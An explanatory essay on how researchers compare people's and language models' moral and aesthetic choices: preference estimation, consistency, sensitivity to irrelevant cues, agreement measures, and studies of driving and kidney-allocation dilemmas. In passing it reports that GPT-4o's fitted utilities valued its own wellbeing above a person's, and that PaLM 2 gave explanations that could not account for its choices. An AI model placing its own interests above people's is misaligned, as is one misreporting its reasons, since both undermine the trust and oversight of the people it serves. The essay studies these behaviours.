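# How people and language models decide in moral, social and aesthetic matters: preference, consistency and sensitivity to cues

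## Judgement without a single correct answer

A large language model is a computer program, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that produces text one piece at a time. People ask these models whether an act was wrong, how to treat a colleague and which of two designs looks better. Researchers can measure a model's accuracy in arithmetic as the share of its answers that are correct, but many moral, social and aesthetic questions have no single correct answer. Researchers can still put these questions to both people and a model and measure decision alignment, the degree to which two deciders make similar decisions, whether or not a correct answer exists. In AI research, "alignment" on its own usually has a wider meaning. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, describe it as the effort to keep a model's behaviour and goals consistent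 with human values and intentions. A model can make the same choices as most people and still fall short of that, since most people may choose badly.

"Social" here covers moral decisions about other people, such as whom to help, how to divide a sum of money or whether to report a friend. It also covers judgements of a person, such as how trustworthy or blameworthy they are.

Two invented cases illustrate the kinds of judgement that can be compared. In the first, a hospital pharmacist may release a particular drug only with a doctor's signature. One night no doctor answers the telephone, and without the drug a patient will probably suffer nerve damage before morning. The pharmacist can break the rule to prevent the greater harm, or follow it. In the second, a library has wall space for only one of two paintings, an abstract canvas in strong colours and a detailed, realistic landscape, and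 someone must judge which is better.

In the pharmacist's place, Anna would release the drug and Ben would not. They differ in preference, a decider's tendency to favour one option over another, which researchers estimate from choices or ratings. A single choice is weak evidence of a tendency. If the case comes back several times over some months, Anna may release the drug every time and Ben four times in ten. These shares are their choice probabilities. Ben's decisions also have less internal consistency, which is how well decisions fit together across repetitions, related choices and equivalent questions. When Anna learns that the nerve damage would heal within a week, she follows the rule and withholds the drug. The same news does not change Ben's choices, but he tends to pick whichever answer is at the top of the page. A cue is any feature of the case, the question or the setting that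 could influence a decision. Cue sensitivity is how far, and in which direction, a decision changes when one cue changes and the rest stays fixed. The prospect of healing is a relevant cue because it could count as a reason for the decision, while the printed order is an irrelevant cue because it could not.

The same distinctions apply to choosing between paintings. Anna picks the abstract canvas and Ben picks the landscape. When they choose again in the spring, Anna picks the abstract again and Ben wavers. Anna might switch to the landscape if a cleaning brought out its greens, whereas Ben might favour whichever painting hangs on the left. A model can resemble people in one of these respects but not the others. For example, it might release the drug as often as most people do, yet change its answer far more than they would when the options are printed in a different order. Comparing only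 how often each option is chosen would miss this difference.

### Why a case may lack an answer key

"No correct answer" can mean different things. It can mean that no fact settles the matter. For example, there may be no common scale for weighing the duty to keep the rule against the duty to prevent harm. It can also mean that a fact exists but people dispute it. Releasing the drug is then either permissible or not, and some of the hospital staff are wrong, but there is no agreed way to find out who. Or it can mean that the right answer depends on the person. An abstract painting can be right for Anna's bedroom and a landscape for Ben's.

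Tang and colleagues list several kinds of case that language models face and that have no agreed answer. These include ethics dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, value dilemmas, such as whether to tell the truth or protect sick children, and preference dilemmas. As an example of a preference dilemma, they ask how a model should rate a picture that only one of two people would like, when one is drawn to vibrant abstraction and the other to realistic detail. The answer there may clearly depend on the person. Tang and colleagues make a stronger claim about ethics and value dilemmas. They conclude that many are philosophically irreducible because centuries of moral philosophy have established no ground truth for them. This does not follow, since we would also expect centuries of disagreement if there were a truth that was very hard to establish.

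### Hume, Kant and faultless disagreement

Philosophers have explored these possibilities mostly through the example of beauty. In *Of the Standard of Taste*, David Hume argues that the standard is the joint verdict of good critics, who have sound sense, delicate perception, practice, a wide range of comparison and no prejudice. He has some sympathy with the common-sense view that a thousand different feelings about one object can all be right, because a feeling, unlike an opinion, refers to nothing beyond itself. But he thinks common sense also finds it as absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton as to think a molehill as high as Tenerife. He explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a barrel of wine, and one detects a hint of leather, the other a hint of iron. The company laughs at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key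 on a leather thong at the bottom. In terms of cues, Hume's critic responds to faint relevant ones and ignores irrelevant ones.

Hume concedes that even good critics will differ because of their temperament or the customs of their age and country. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can decide between these preferences. Hume therefore accepts that the answer to some disputes depends on the person, though in others somebody is wrong. He makes less allowance for moral differences. He thinks a poem is worse if it shows vicious conduct without any sign of blame, whatever the customs of its time.

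Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Judgement*, draws the line elsewhere, between the pleasant and the beautiful. A man who says that Canary wine is pleasant will accept the correction that it is pleasant to him. But Kant thinks it would be ridiculous for him to call a house "beautiful for me", because to call a thing beautiful is to demand the same satisfaction from everybody. Kant knows that people often refuse to agree despite this demand, and he holds that no rule or argument can force anyone to find a coat, a house or a flower beautiful. On his account, Anna and Ben disagree when they argue over which painting is beautiful, but not when each reports which is pleasant to look at.

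Surveys so far suggest that most ordinary people do not make this demand. Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019), in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?*, describe earlier studies in which Cova and Pain gave 60 French undergraduates short descriptions of disagreements. The students could answer that one party was right and the other wrong, that both were right, that both were wrong, or that it made no sense to speak of correctness. Most said that one party was right in a dispute over who wrote a novel, but chose the last answer for disputes over the taste of a dish or the beauty of a painting, a song or a landscape. Cova and colleagues then questioned more than 2,000 people in 19 countries. Answers varied a good deal by country, but most respondents did not treat their own aesthetic judgements as valid for others.

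The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) disputes what such questionnaires can reveal. It argues that people who say taste is all relative still judge music and household objects as though some judgements were better than others. The warning is fair, since people's beliefs about their judgements may not match how they judge. But it does not establish Kant's claim about ordinary practice, which would need separate evidence.

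Max Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) defines a disagreement as faultless if one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the opposite. Both know the works well and have thought about them. Most people would say that neither is at fault, but a short proof seems to rule this out. Either Matisse is better or he is not. If he is, Felicity's belief is false, and if he is not, Olivia's is. Believing something false is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake.

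The responses to the proof match the different senses of "no correct answer" quite closely. A realist accepts the proof and holds that one of the two people is wrong, even if nobody can ever tell which. A milder realist adds that the one who is wrong may have made no mistake in reasoning. Kölbel finds this odd, because a thinker who had overlooked nothing should have withheld judgement instead of forming a false belief. Hu (2020) defends a version of this milder view in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*. An older kind of expressivist says that "Matisse is better" merely voices a preference and is neither true nor false, so there is no fact to settle and, strictly, no disagreement.

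One could also say that Olivia means only that she prefers Matisse. Kölbel objects that people need to distinguish a judgement from a preference. Someone who changes her mind about Matisse on Wednesday can think that her judgement on Monday was false, even though it is still true that she preferred him on Monday. Kölbel instead makes truth relative to a perspective, so that the mistake is believing something that is not true from one's own perspective. The rules of thought require everybody to agree on how many chairs are in a room, but not on whether sardines are tasty. This is the most careful version of the idea that the right answer depends on the person, but the puzzle does not require it. Schafer (2011) argues in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism* that a realist can account for the same cases.

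Realism has more defenders in ethics. Moral realism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* explains, is the thesis that there are moral truths independent of what people think and do. Its critics argue that the best explanation of wide and lasting moral disagreement is that no such truths exist. Enoch (2009), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, replies that some arguments from disagreement fail outright and that others pose challenges that realists should be able to meet. Singh (2020), in *Moral Realism and Expert Disagreement*, argues that if lasting disagreement among experts shows that there is no fact, it also counts against the critics' own position, because philosophers disagree widely and persistently about whether moral realism is true. *Moral Disagreement, Anti-Realism, and the Worry about Overgeneralization* contends that this rejoinder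 is rather weak. Even if it is, the critics' argument is still an inference to the best explanation, and some people in a ward divided over the pharmacist's choice could still be mistaken.

### Comparison without a key

People and models can be compared without resolving any of this. Suppose that 70 of 100 people would release the drug and that a model chooses release in 70 of 100 runs. Both would be 70 per cent accurate if releasing it were correct, and 30 per cent accurate if keeping the rule were correct. If no fact settled the case, neither would have an accuracy. The two shares match in all three cases. Internal consistency can be measured from a single decider's decisions, by comparing them with one another.

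Dividing cues into relevant and irrelevant depends on a view about what counts as a reason, but for the clearest cues that view is modest. A realist, a relativist and one of Hume's critics can all accept that an answer's position on the page is no reason to release a drug.

### How a language model arrives at a decision

To get a decision from a model, a researcher sends it a prompt, a text containing the case, the question and any instructions. The model divides this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the permitted answers in the pharmacist's case are "release" and "keep", the model might give them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure until the answer is complete. Until the program draws an answer, the model's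 decision is therefore a probability distribution. Tang and colleagues write it as p(D | A₁, A₂, C), the probability of a decision D given two competing actions or values, A₁ and A₂, and a context C.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "release" stays at 0.7. It rises to about 0.77 at a temperature of 0.7 and falls to about 0.60 at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "release" approaches 1. The same model can therefore give more or less consistent answers depending on the temperature the researcher picks.

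Some providers do not disclose the probabilities, so researchers often send the same prompt many times and count the answers. In the usual set-up, nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the researcher copies it into the prompt. This independence is hard to achieve with people because they can remember their earlier answers. Anna, for example, may repeat her choice in the spring only because she remembers making it.

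The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the model's parameters, often many billions of numbers, so that it predicts the next token in a vast body of text, most of it written by people with widely differing moral views and tastes. Later, people rate or compare the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they favoured more probable. A model's choice may therefore reflect the many authors, the much smaller group of raters, or the instructions the developer gave those raters, and one cannot tell which from the choice alone.

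Many current models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the answer then depends on that reasoning. In one run a model may focus on the patient and answer "release", while in another it may focus on the purpose of the signature and answer "keep". The choice probability is an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced, so a researcher can estimate it only by running the whole process repeatedly.

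In a survey of people, each respondent is a person. For a model, a respondent could be a single call, a model version, or a model version with a particular prompt, and the choice affects the statistics. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2025) put 60 scenarios to 30 people and to two older GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. They called each model 30 times per scenario, at a temperature of 0.7, so that the answers would vary somewhat as people's do. They compared impersonal dilemmas, such as turning a runaway boxcar towards one person, with personal ones, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop it. The effect size, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the spread among respondents, was 0.69 for the people and 12.11 for text-davinci-003.

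The roughly seventeenfold ratio does not measure how much more sensitive the model is than a person. The spread among 30 people includes real differences in upbringing, temperament and conviction, while 30 calls to one model differ only by chance. Dividing by that smaller spread makes the model's figure very large. Garcia and colleagues may well be right that personal framing moved the models more.

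It is safer to treat one model version, with a fixed prompt and fixed settings, as one decider, and its calls as that decider's repeated decisions. Even then, a model that releases the drug in 70 of 100 calls could equally be compared to a crowd in which 70 people would always release it and 30 never would, or to one pharmacist who releases it on seven nights out of ten.

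## What a preference is and how it is estimated

A preference compares at least two options, so Anna can prefer the abstract canvas to the landscape and still dislike both. A preference also differs from a belief about what others prefer. Anna may choose the abstract canvas and expect most of the library's visitors to choose the landscape. A rating scores one painting on its own. Anna may rate both paintings 6 out of 7 and still pick the abstract one whenever she has to choose. Ratings are therefore coarse evidence of preference, and they also depend on how each person uses the scale.

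People also state principles that they do not follow. Ben may say that a patient's health comes before any rule and then withhold the drug. A model's stated reasons may also fail to explain its choices. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, put driving dilemmas to several models and asked PaLM 2, Google's 2023 model, to explain some of its choices. It often answered that fewer people would die, even when the two groups were the same size and this reason could not have favoured either.

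A single answer does not establish a preference either, because a model's next call may give the opposite one.

### Choice, advice and prediction

A researcher can ask a model whether it would itself release the drug, whether it would advise a pharmacist to release it, or how many pharmacists would release it. These answers can differ without contradicting each other. Anna might release the drug but advise a trainee to keep the rule, because the trainee would lose his job. The third answer is a prediction, and a survey of pharmacists could show that it is wrong.

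Researchers differ in which of these they ask for. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described two states of the world and asked models which they would prefer. Takemoto asked which outcome was "better for autonomous driving", a question about how cars should behave. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, wrote scenarios that mimic situations in which users ask a model for advice.

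The difference matters most when advice is compared with choices. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compares the recommendations of 25 models with the preferences people express. Where people are divided, the two distributions differ widely, because each model recommends much the same action every time. Part of that gap may come from comparing advice with preferences. If 60 in 100 people would release the drug, an adviser who finds the case for release slightly stronger has no reason to advise against it four times in ten.

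Careful wording does not fully solve the problem. One of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues offered was "You receive a kayak." A model has no use for a kayak, but it learned to answer from text written by people, and some people do want kayaks. When it picks the kayak over ten dollars, its answer doesn't show whether it is giving its own preference or predicting a person's.

### Choice shares and the marginal action likelihood

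The simplest estimate of a preference is a choice share. Scherrer and colleagues define a model's action likelihood as the total probability of all answers that mean the same action, so "release", "I would release it" and "A" count together. An estimate from repeated calls becomes more precise with more calls. If a model chooses release in 70 of 100 calls, the estimate is 0.70, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.09 either way. If it chooses release in 14 of 20 calls, the estimate is the same but the margin is about 0.20.

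Takemoto discarded answers in which the model chose neither action, about 5 per cent of those from GPT-4 and about 20 per cent of those from the smallest Llama 2 chat model. If a model declines mainly the hardest cases, the remaining answers cover mostly the easier ones.

A choice share also belongs to one exact prompt. Scherrer and colleagues therefore put each scenario in six question forms, which combine three templates with two orders of the actions. In one template the model picks a letter, in another it repeats the action it chooses, and in the third it compares the two actions. The marginal action likelihood is the weighted average over these forms:

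p(a | Z(x)) = Σ p(z) · p(a | z(x))

Here x is the scenario, Z is the set of question forms, z(x) is the scenario in one of those forms, and p(z) is the weight the researcher gives that form. Suppose the probabilities of "release" are 0.9 and 0.7 in the two orders of the letter template, 0.8 and 0.6 in the repeating template, and 0.7 and 0.5 in the comparing template. With equal weights, the marginal action likelihood is 0.70. It rises to 0.80 if the researcher uses only the letter template because they think users only ever ask for a letter.

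Scherrer and colleagues weighted the forms equally, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how often real users choose each form, so the weighting is the analyst's decision. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) uses the same method, calling each of 22 models ten times in each of the six forms, or 60 times per scenario. Averaging over the forms removes a bias towards whichever action comes first, but it can also hide that bias, because a model that always picks the first action scores 0.5, the same as a model that picks each action half the time in every form.

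### Paired comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

Choice shares for separate pairs do not by themselves give an overall ranking. If the library has 40 paintings, there are 780 possible pairs, and the librarian wants one ranking. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a score s and assumes that the probability of choosing option i over option j depends only on the difference between their scores:

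P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

This makes the difference in scores equal to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing i. Suppose visitors choose the abstract canvas over the landscape 15 times in 20. The odds are 15 to 5, or 3, so the abstract's score is higher by ln 3, about 1.10. Only differences between scores matter, so the landscape's score can be set to zero.

If a portrait is added and loses to the landscape 12 times in 20, the odds against it are 1.5, and its score is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, below the landscape's. The abstract should then lead the portrait by about 1.50, so visitors should choose it over the portrait about 82 per cent of the time. If they choose the portrait more often than the abstract, no set of scores can reproduce all three results, and researchers use a computer program to find the scores that make the whole set of choices most probable.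 They usually fit the scores to some of the pairs and test how well those scores predict the rest. An option that wins every comparison needs special treatment, because its best-fitting score is infinite.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes how to collect the comparisons from a model. For every pair, the researcher labels the options with two random letters, writes the question in several wordings and in both orders, and calls the model repeatedly with each version. The researcher then discards answers that name neither label and tabulates how often each option beat each other option. The paper's main claim is that several underlying rankings predict a model's choices better than one. A single ranking would also poorly predict the choices of a person who judges some paintings by colour and others by craftsmanship.

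Mazeika and colleagues used an older, related model, the Thurstone model, in which an option's worth varies from one occasion to the next. Each option has an average worth μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 1, the abstract's 15 wins in 20 put it about 0.95 ahead instead of 1.10. The scores are therefore on different scales, though the two models usually rank the options similarly.

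### Conjoint designs and the average marginal component effect

The librarian can use a conjoint design to find out whether visitors prefer strong colours, large canvases or local artists, which a ranking of whole paintings does not show. The librarian varies all such features at random and asks visitors to choose between the resulting options. The average marginal component effect of a feature is the average change in the probability of choosing an option when that feature changes, across all combinations of the other features. If visitors choose 58 per cent of the paintings by local artists and 42 per cent of the others, the effect of local origin is 0.16. Because the features are assigned at random, this difference is likely to come from the artist's origin and not from, say, the painting's size.

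Takemoto used the design of the Moral Machine experiment, in which people decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. He generated 50,000 pairs of outcomes, of which GPT-4 received 10,000. For each model, he estimated nine effects, including those of species, age, the number of lives and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. A positive effect of species meant that the model spared humans more often than pets.

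An average effect depends on the mix of cases. Suppose learning that the patient is a child makes pharmacists 30 percentage points more likely to release the drug when the damage is permanent, but 10 points less likely when it would heal. If half the cases involve permanent damage, the average effect is 10 points. If four-fifths do, it is 22 points. Two studies can therefore report different average effects for deciders who behave identically. The average effect also measures cue sensitivity. Sauter and Schirmer use it this way when they change a single feature of a moral scenario and average the change in the marginal action likelihood.

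### Measures of agreement that conflict

The simplest way to compare the estimated preferences of people and a model is majority agreement, the share of cases in which the majority of people and the majority of the model's answers favour the same option. It does not measure how large each majority is. For moral dilemmas, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses a second measure, the absolute difference between the share of people who find an action acceptable and the share of a model's answers that rate it acceptable.

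Cross-entropy penalises a model for giving a low probability to answers people gave. If a share p of people choose an option and the model gives it probability q, the cross-entropy with natural logarithms is −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]. Suppose people split 60 to 40 over the pharmacist's case. The table compares three invented models.

| Model | Probability of the majority option | Matches the majority | Absolute difference | Cross-entropy |
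|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | Yes | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.98 | Yes | 0.38 | 1.58 |
| C | 0.45 | No | 0.15 | 0.72 |

A and B both favour the majority answer, but B scores badly on the last two measures because it gives a probability of only 0.02 to an answer that 40 per cent of people chose. C favours the minority answer but scores far better than B on those measures. The lowest possible cross-entropy here is 0.67, which a model gets by matching the people's split exactly. For a 90 to 10 split the minimum is about 0.33, so an average over many cases depends partly on how divided people were.

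Agreement and cross-entropy can also rank real models differently. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked 25 people about each of 144 stories whether someone or something had caused the outcome. They sorted both the people's and the models' answers into yes, no and ambiguous. The older GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 agreed with people on 41.3 per cent of the stories, and the small model Alpaca-7B on 32.3 per cent. But Alpaca's cross-entropy was much better, at 0.65 against 1.39, even though it separated yes from no barely better than chance on the stories where people gave a clear answer. It probably gave middling probabilities for almost every story, which avoids large penalties. GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than either model, at 43.1 per cent, but Nie and colleagues warn against comparing chat models with the others because they obtained the chat models' answers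 in a different way.

Takemoto treated the nine average effects as coordinates and measured the straight-line distance between each model's profile and the human one. A model can be close to people on this measure and still disagree with them about many individual cases. It can also agree with them about every case for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) finds that the strongest models often match the majority of human annotators on ethical judgements but give systematically different moral reasons.

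The right measure depends on what the model is meant to represent. Model A is clearly better than model B for simulating a crowd. But if the model is meant to act as one pharmacist, B's near-certainty is not in itself a fault, since Anna also releases the drug every time.

### Do models have preferences?

All these methods produce numbers whether or not the decider has anything that deserves the name "preference". Models plainly favour some options over others. The dispute is over something stronger, namely whether a model has stable values that explain its choices. The argument that it does runs as follows:

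1. A model's choices fit a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number.
2. The fit improves as models become more capable.
3. Evaluation appears as a direction inside the model, and changing the model along that direction changes its judgements.
4. Stable values explain these facts better than the alternatives do.

Mazeika and colleagues supply most of the evidence for the first two premises. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as a fall in global poverty or a gift of $500,000. For most experiments they repeated each prompt ten times, and they averaged over both orders of the options. They then fitted the Thurstone model and tested it on held-back choices. Its accuracy rose steadily with the scale of the language models. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent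 of sampled triples violated transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports similarly good fits, with more than 85 per cent accuracy on held-back pairs in all 28 combinations of model and topic.

This rules out the idea that the choices are mostly random, but the models could still be predicting what most people would prefer. A utility function would also fit those predictions well, and more capable models would predict better. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models resemble one another, and they suggest overlapping training data as the cause. Increasingly good predictions of the same people would also make the utilities more alike. Their stranger findings are harder to explain as prediction. For instance, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own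 wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

The link with capability is also less certain among recent models. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote stronger and weaker versions of some of the same outcomes. Each outcome improved through seven levels, and a coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one over the same alternative. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model, passed this test in 25.3 per cent of cases, the mid-sized Mini in 54.1 per cent and the full model in 41.3 per cent. With reasoning on, the figures were 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 per cent. The test is strict, since one small decrease counts as a failure, and results from three models in one family cannot overturn a trend across 23 models. But the largest model did not do best, and turning reasoning on helped about as much as choosing a different model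 size.

The most detailed evidence on evaluation inside the model comes from *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025). They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." A model processes text in successive layers, each of which turns it into a long list of numbers. Lu and colleagues looked for the direction in which these numbers varied most from statement to statement. At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26.3 per cent of the variation, and a statement's position along it correlated at 0.892 with the model's choice. When they changed the numbers along this direction, the model's judgements shifted accordingly. The change also affected how positive the model judged news headlines to be, and it shifted choices between "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple"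 and "banana". Seven other models had a similar direction.

The choice between supporting and opposing does not depend only on the last step of producing an answer. But the direction that separated supporting from opposing also separated true statements about alphabetical order from false ones almost perfectly. Lu and colleagues conclude that this direction combines what the model treats as good with what it accepts as true. A model could therefore move along the direction just by agreeing with a statement, without favouring anything. They also leave open whether the direction affects aesthetic judgements.

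*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring preference, because it derives a direction from the choices that Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B make between tasks. The sign along this direction flips when the model plays an evil persona, which supports the view that the direction tracks evaluation of the task and not just its content. The flip also raises the possibility that the preferences belong to the character the model is playing.

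### The objection from the format of the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that such patterns can come from how researchers ask. Mazeika and colleagues, using prompts that allowed only two answers, had reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o about the same 11 countries on both a four-point scale that forced it to lean one way and a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. The four-point scale again produced a ranking of countries, but on the five-point scale the model chose "No preference" in every comparison. Khan and colleagues also found, across five models, that trivial format changes often moved survey answers by more than a typical difference between countries.

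Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They noticed that models sometimes choose "A" whichever outcome it stands for, and interpret this as a way to express indifference when the prompt requires a choice. Averaging over both orders of the outcomes counts such answers as an even split, and the utility model then fits much better. GPT-4o's utilities also stayed much the same across seven languages and several sets of answer labels. But all these checks required the model to choose, so they cannot show what happens when it may decline.

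A ten-to-one exchange rate can also come from a mild preference if utility rises slowly with the number of lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of N lives with the curve a ln N + b. Suppose, with invented figures, that a is 0.2 for both countries and that each outcome has a variance of 1. A ten-to-one rate then requires a utility gap of 0.2 × ln 10, about 0.46, between equal numbers of lives. In the Thurstone model, that gap means choosing the Japanese lives 63 per cent of the time.

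A "no preference" answer does not prove indifference either. The model may be following a rule against ranking lives by nationality and still lean one way when forced to choose, as people do. Khan and colleagues tested the neutral option on one model and on a topic where developers have an obvious reason to train for equal treatment. They also averaged ratings instead of deriving exchange rates, and they do not claim that all such evaluations are invalid. Their result undermines the claim that GPT-4o has "deeply ingrained biases" about nationality, but it does not show that a model would stop ranking a cured child above a kayak if it were offered a neutral option.

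A better test of stable values would be whether they affect what a model does when nobody asks it to compare outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to this by asking open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, but these questions were still about preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* sets models a competitive task and tells them that a sponsor will fund a particular outcome if their entry wins. If fitted utilities worked as incentives, models should produce better entries when they rank the outcome highly. The paper's title indicates that the utilities do not work this way. This is evidence against the models having values that drive behaviour, but it is not decisive, since a conscientious worker might also do equally good work whether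 or not they favoured the cause.

Researchers can at least avoid hiding indifference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds "Equal" and "Depends" to the two actions in each dilemma. It ranks the model's values using only the answers that choose an action, and reports the share of neutral answers separately. For GPT-4o and the 11 countries, this method would report 100 per cent neutral answers and no ranking.

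## Moral preferences of people and models

A model's choice probabilities can differ from people's in two ways. The model can favor a different option from most people, or it can favor the same option but show none of people's doubt or disagreement. A single figure for the gap between people and models usually combines the two. They should be kept separate because a model that favors a different option would often give people an answer they reject, while a model that is too certain would usually give them the answer they expected and hide that many others disagree.

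### Driving dilemmas

The Moral Machine researchers collected people's answers to driving dilemmas through a website and published the average effects of the nine attributes in 2018. People strongly favoured humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They had milder preferences for people who were crossing legally, had high status or were physically fit, and only slight preferences for women over men and for pedestrians over passengers.

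When Takemoto put cases of this kind to four models from 2023, the preferences of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest to people's, and those of PaLM 2 were furthest from them. GPT-4's preferences were mostly in the same direction as people's, but several were much stronger. PaLM 2 slightly favoured the smaller group, and the smallest Llama 2 chat model showed little preference between humans and pets. Takemoto left out a larger Llama 2 model because it declined to choose in almost every case.

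*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) extended the test to 52 models, all from 2023 and 2024. On its scale, an effect of 0.6 for species means a person or model spares the humans in 80 per cent of choices between humans and pets, and an effect of 0.9 means 95 per cent. The table gives approximate effects for six attributes, with a range where the paper reports two figures for people.

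| Preference | People | GPT-4 | Most GPT-4o versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | over 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Larger group over smaller | 0.6 to 0.7 | over 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Lawful over unlawful | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | over 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Both models leaned the same way as people on every attribute except fitness, and otherwise differed mostly in how strong their preferences were. The models' preferences were not always stronger than people's. GPT-4o favoured the young with an effect of only 0.2, against 0.5 for people, and age hardly affected the choices of the later versions of GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku leaned the opposite way from people on several attributes, favouring passengers over pedestrians, the unfit over the fit, and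 people of low status over people of high status.

Among open-weight models, the larger ones had preferences closer to people's, and those with more than 10 billion parameters were relatively close. Newer versions were not reliably closer. GPT-4 barely changed between March 2023 and January 2024. The update from Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet brought the model closer to people, while the corresponding Haiku update took it further away. Between two releases under the same name, Gemini 1.5 Flash went from an effect of −0.7, strongly favouring passengers, to 0.7, strongly favouring pedestrians. Both values are far from the human 0.1.

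Ahmad and Takemoto measure closeness by straight-line distance, which treats effects of 0.9 and 0.3 as equally far from the human 0.6, so it cannot distinguish a model whose preference is too strong from one whose preference is too weak. The human 0.6 is also an average over many people. If most visitors had firm views but did not all agree, a typical visitor's answers might look much like GPT-4's 0.9. The Moral Machine results show that several models have stronger preferences than the human average, but not that their preferences are firmer than an individual person's.

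### Which patient gets the kidney

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, come closer to measuring doubt. They took cases and answers from earlier studies in which people chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They gave the same cases to nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The cases leave out medical compatibility and other practical constraints on real transplants.

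The first set has 14 pairs of patients, who differ in age, in how much they drank before their diagnosis and in how many family members depend on them. Each model went through the set 60 times. When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models almost always agreed with most people and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They agreed much less reliably about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents, unlike most people. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models preferred patients with more, but did not agree with most people when age or drinking also differed.

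A second set shows how people and models rank the attributes against each other. It combines two ages (30 and 70), two levels of drinking and two states of health into eight patients, and pairs every patient with every other. All the models agreed with 289 people about the two most favoured and two least favoured patients. Among the other four, people tended to put age before drinking, while many models put drinking first. The models also made fewer trade-offs between attributes. People might choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer, whereas both DeepSeek models always chose the younger. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' age or health. Philosophers call such a ranking lexical, meaning that no amount of a lower value can make up for any loss of a higher one.

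The third set contrasts easy cases with cases that had divided people in earlier research. When one patient was better on every attribute, more than 90 per cent of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. In several of the divisive cases, most models chose the patient whom most people rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to serious crimes, to the years of life the transplant would add and to the hours the patient could work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list and to obesity. Making a model less certain would not remove this difference, because the models and people favoured different patients.

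The models' answers also varied less than people's. In the first set, 17.31 per cent of people's answers went against the majority choice, while the models' figures ranged from 0.24 per cent (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.19 per cent (Claude 3.5 Haiku). Dickerson and colleagues recognise that this compares many people with repeated calls to one model. They argue that a hospital would use one model repeatedly, so the spread of its answers should match the public's. That is a reasonable standard for a system meant to represent the public, but the comparison doesn't show whether any one person would answer less consistently than the model.

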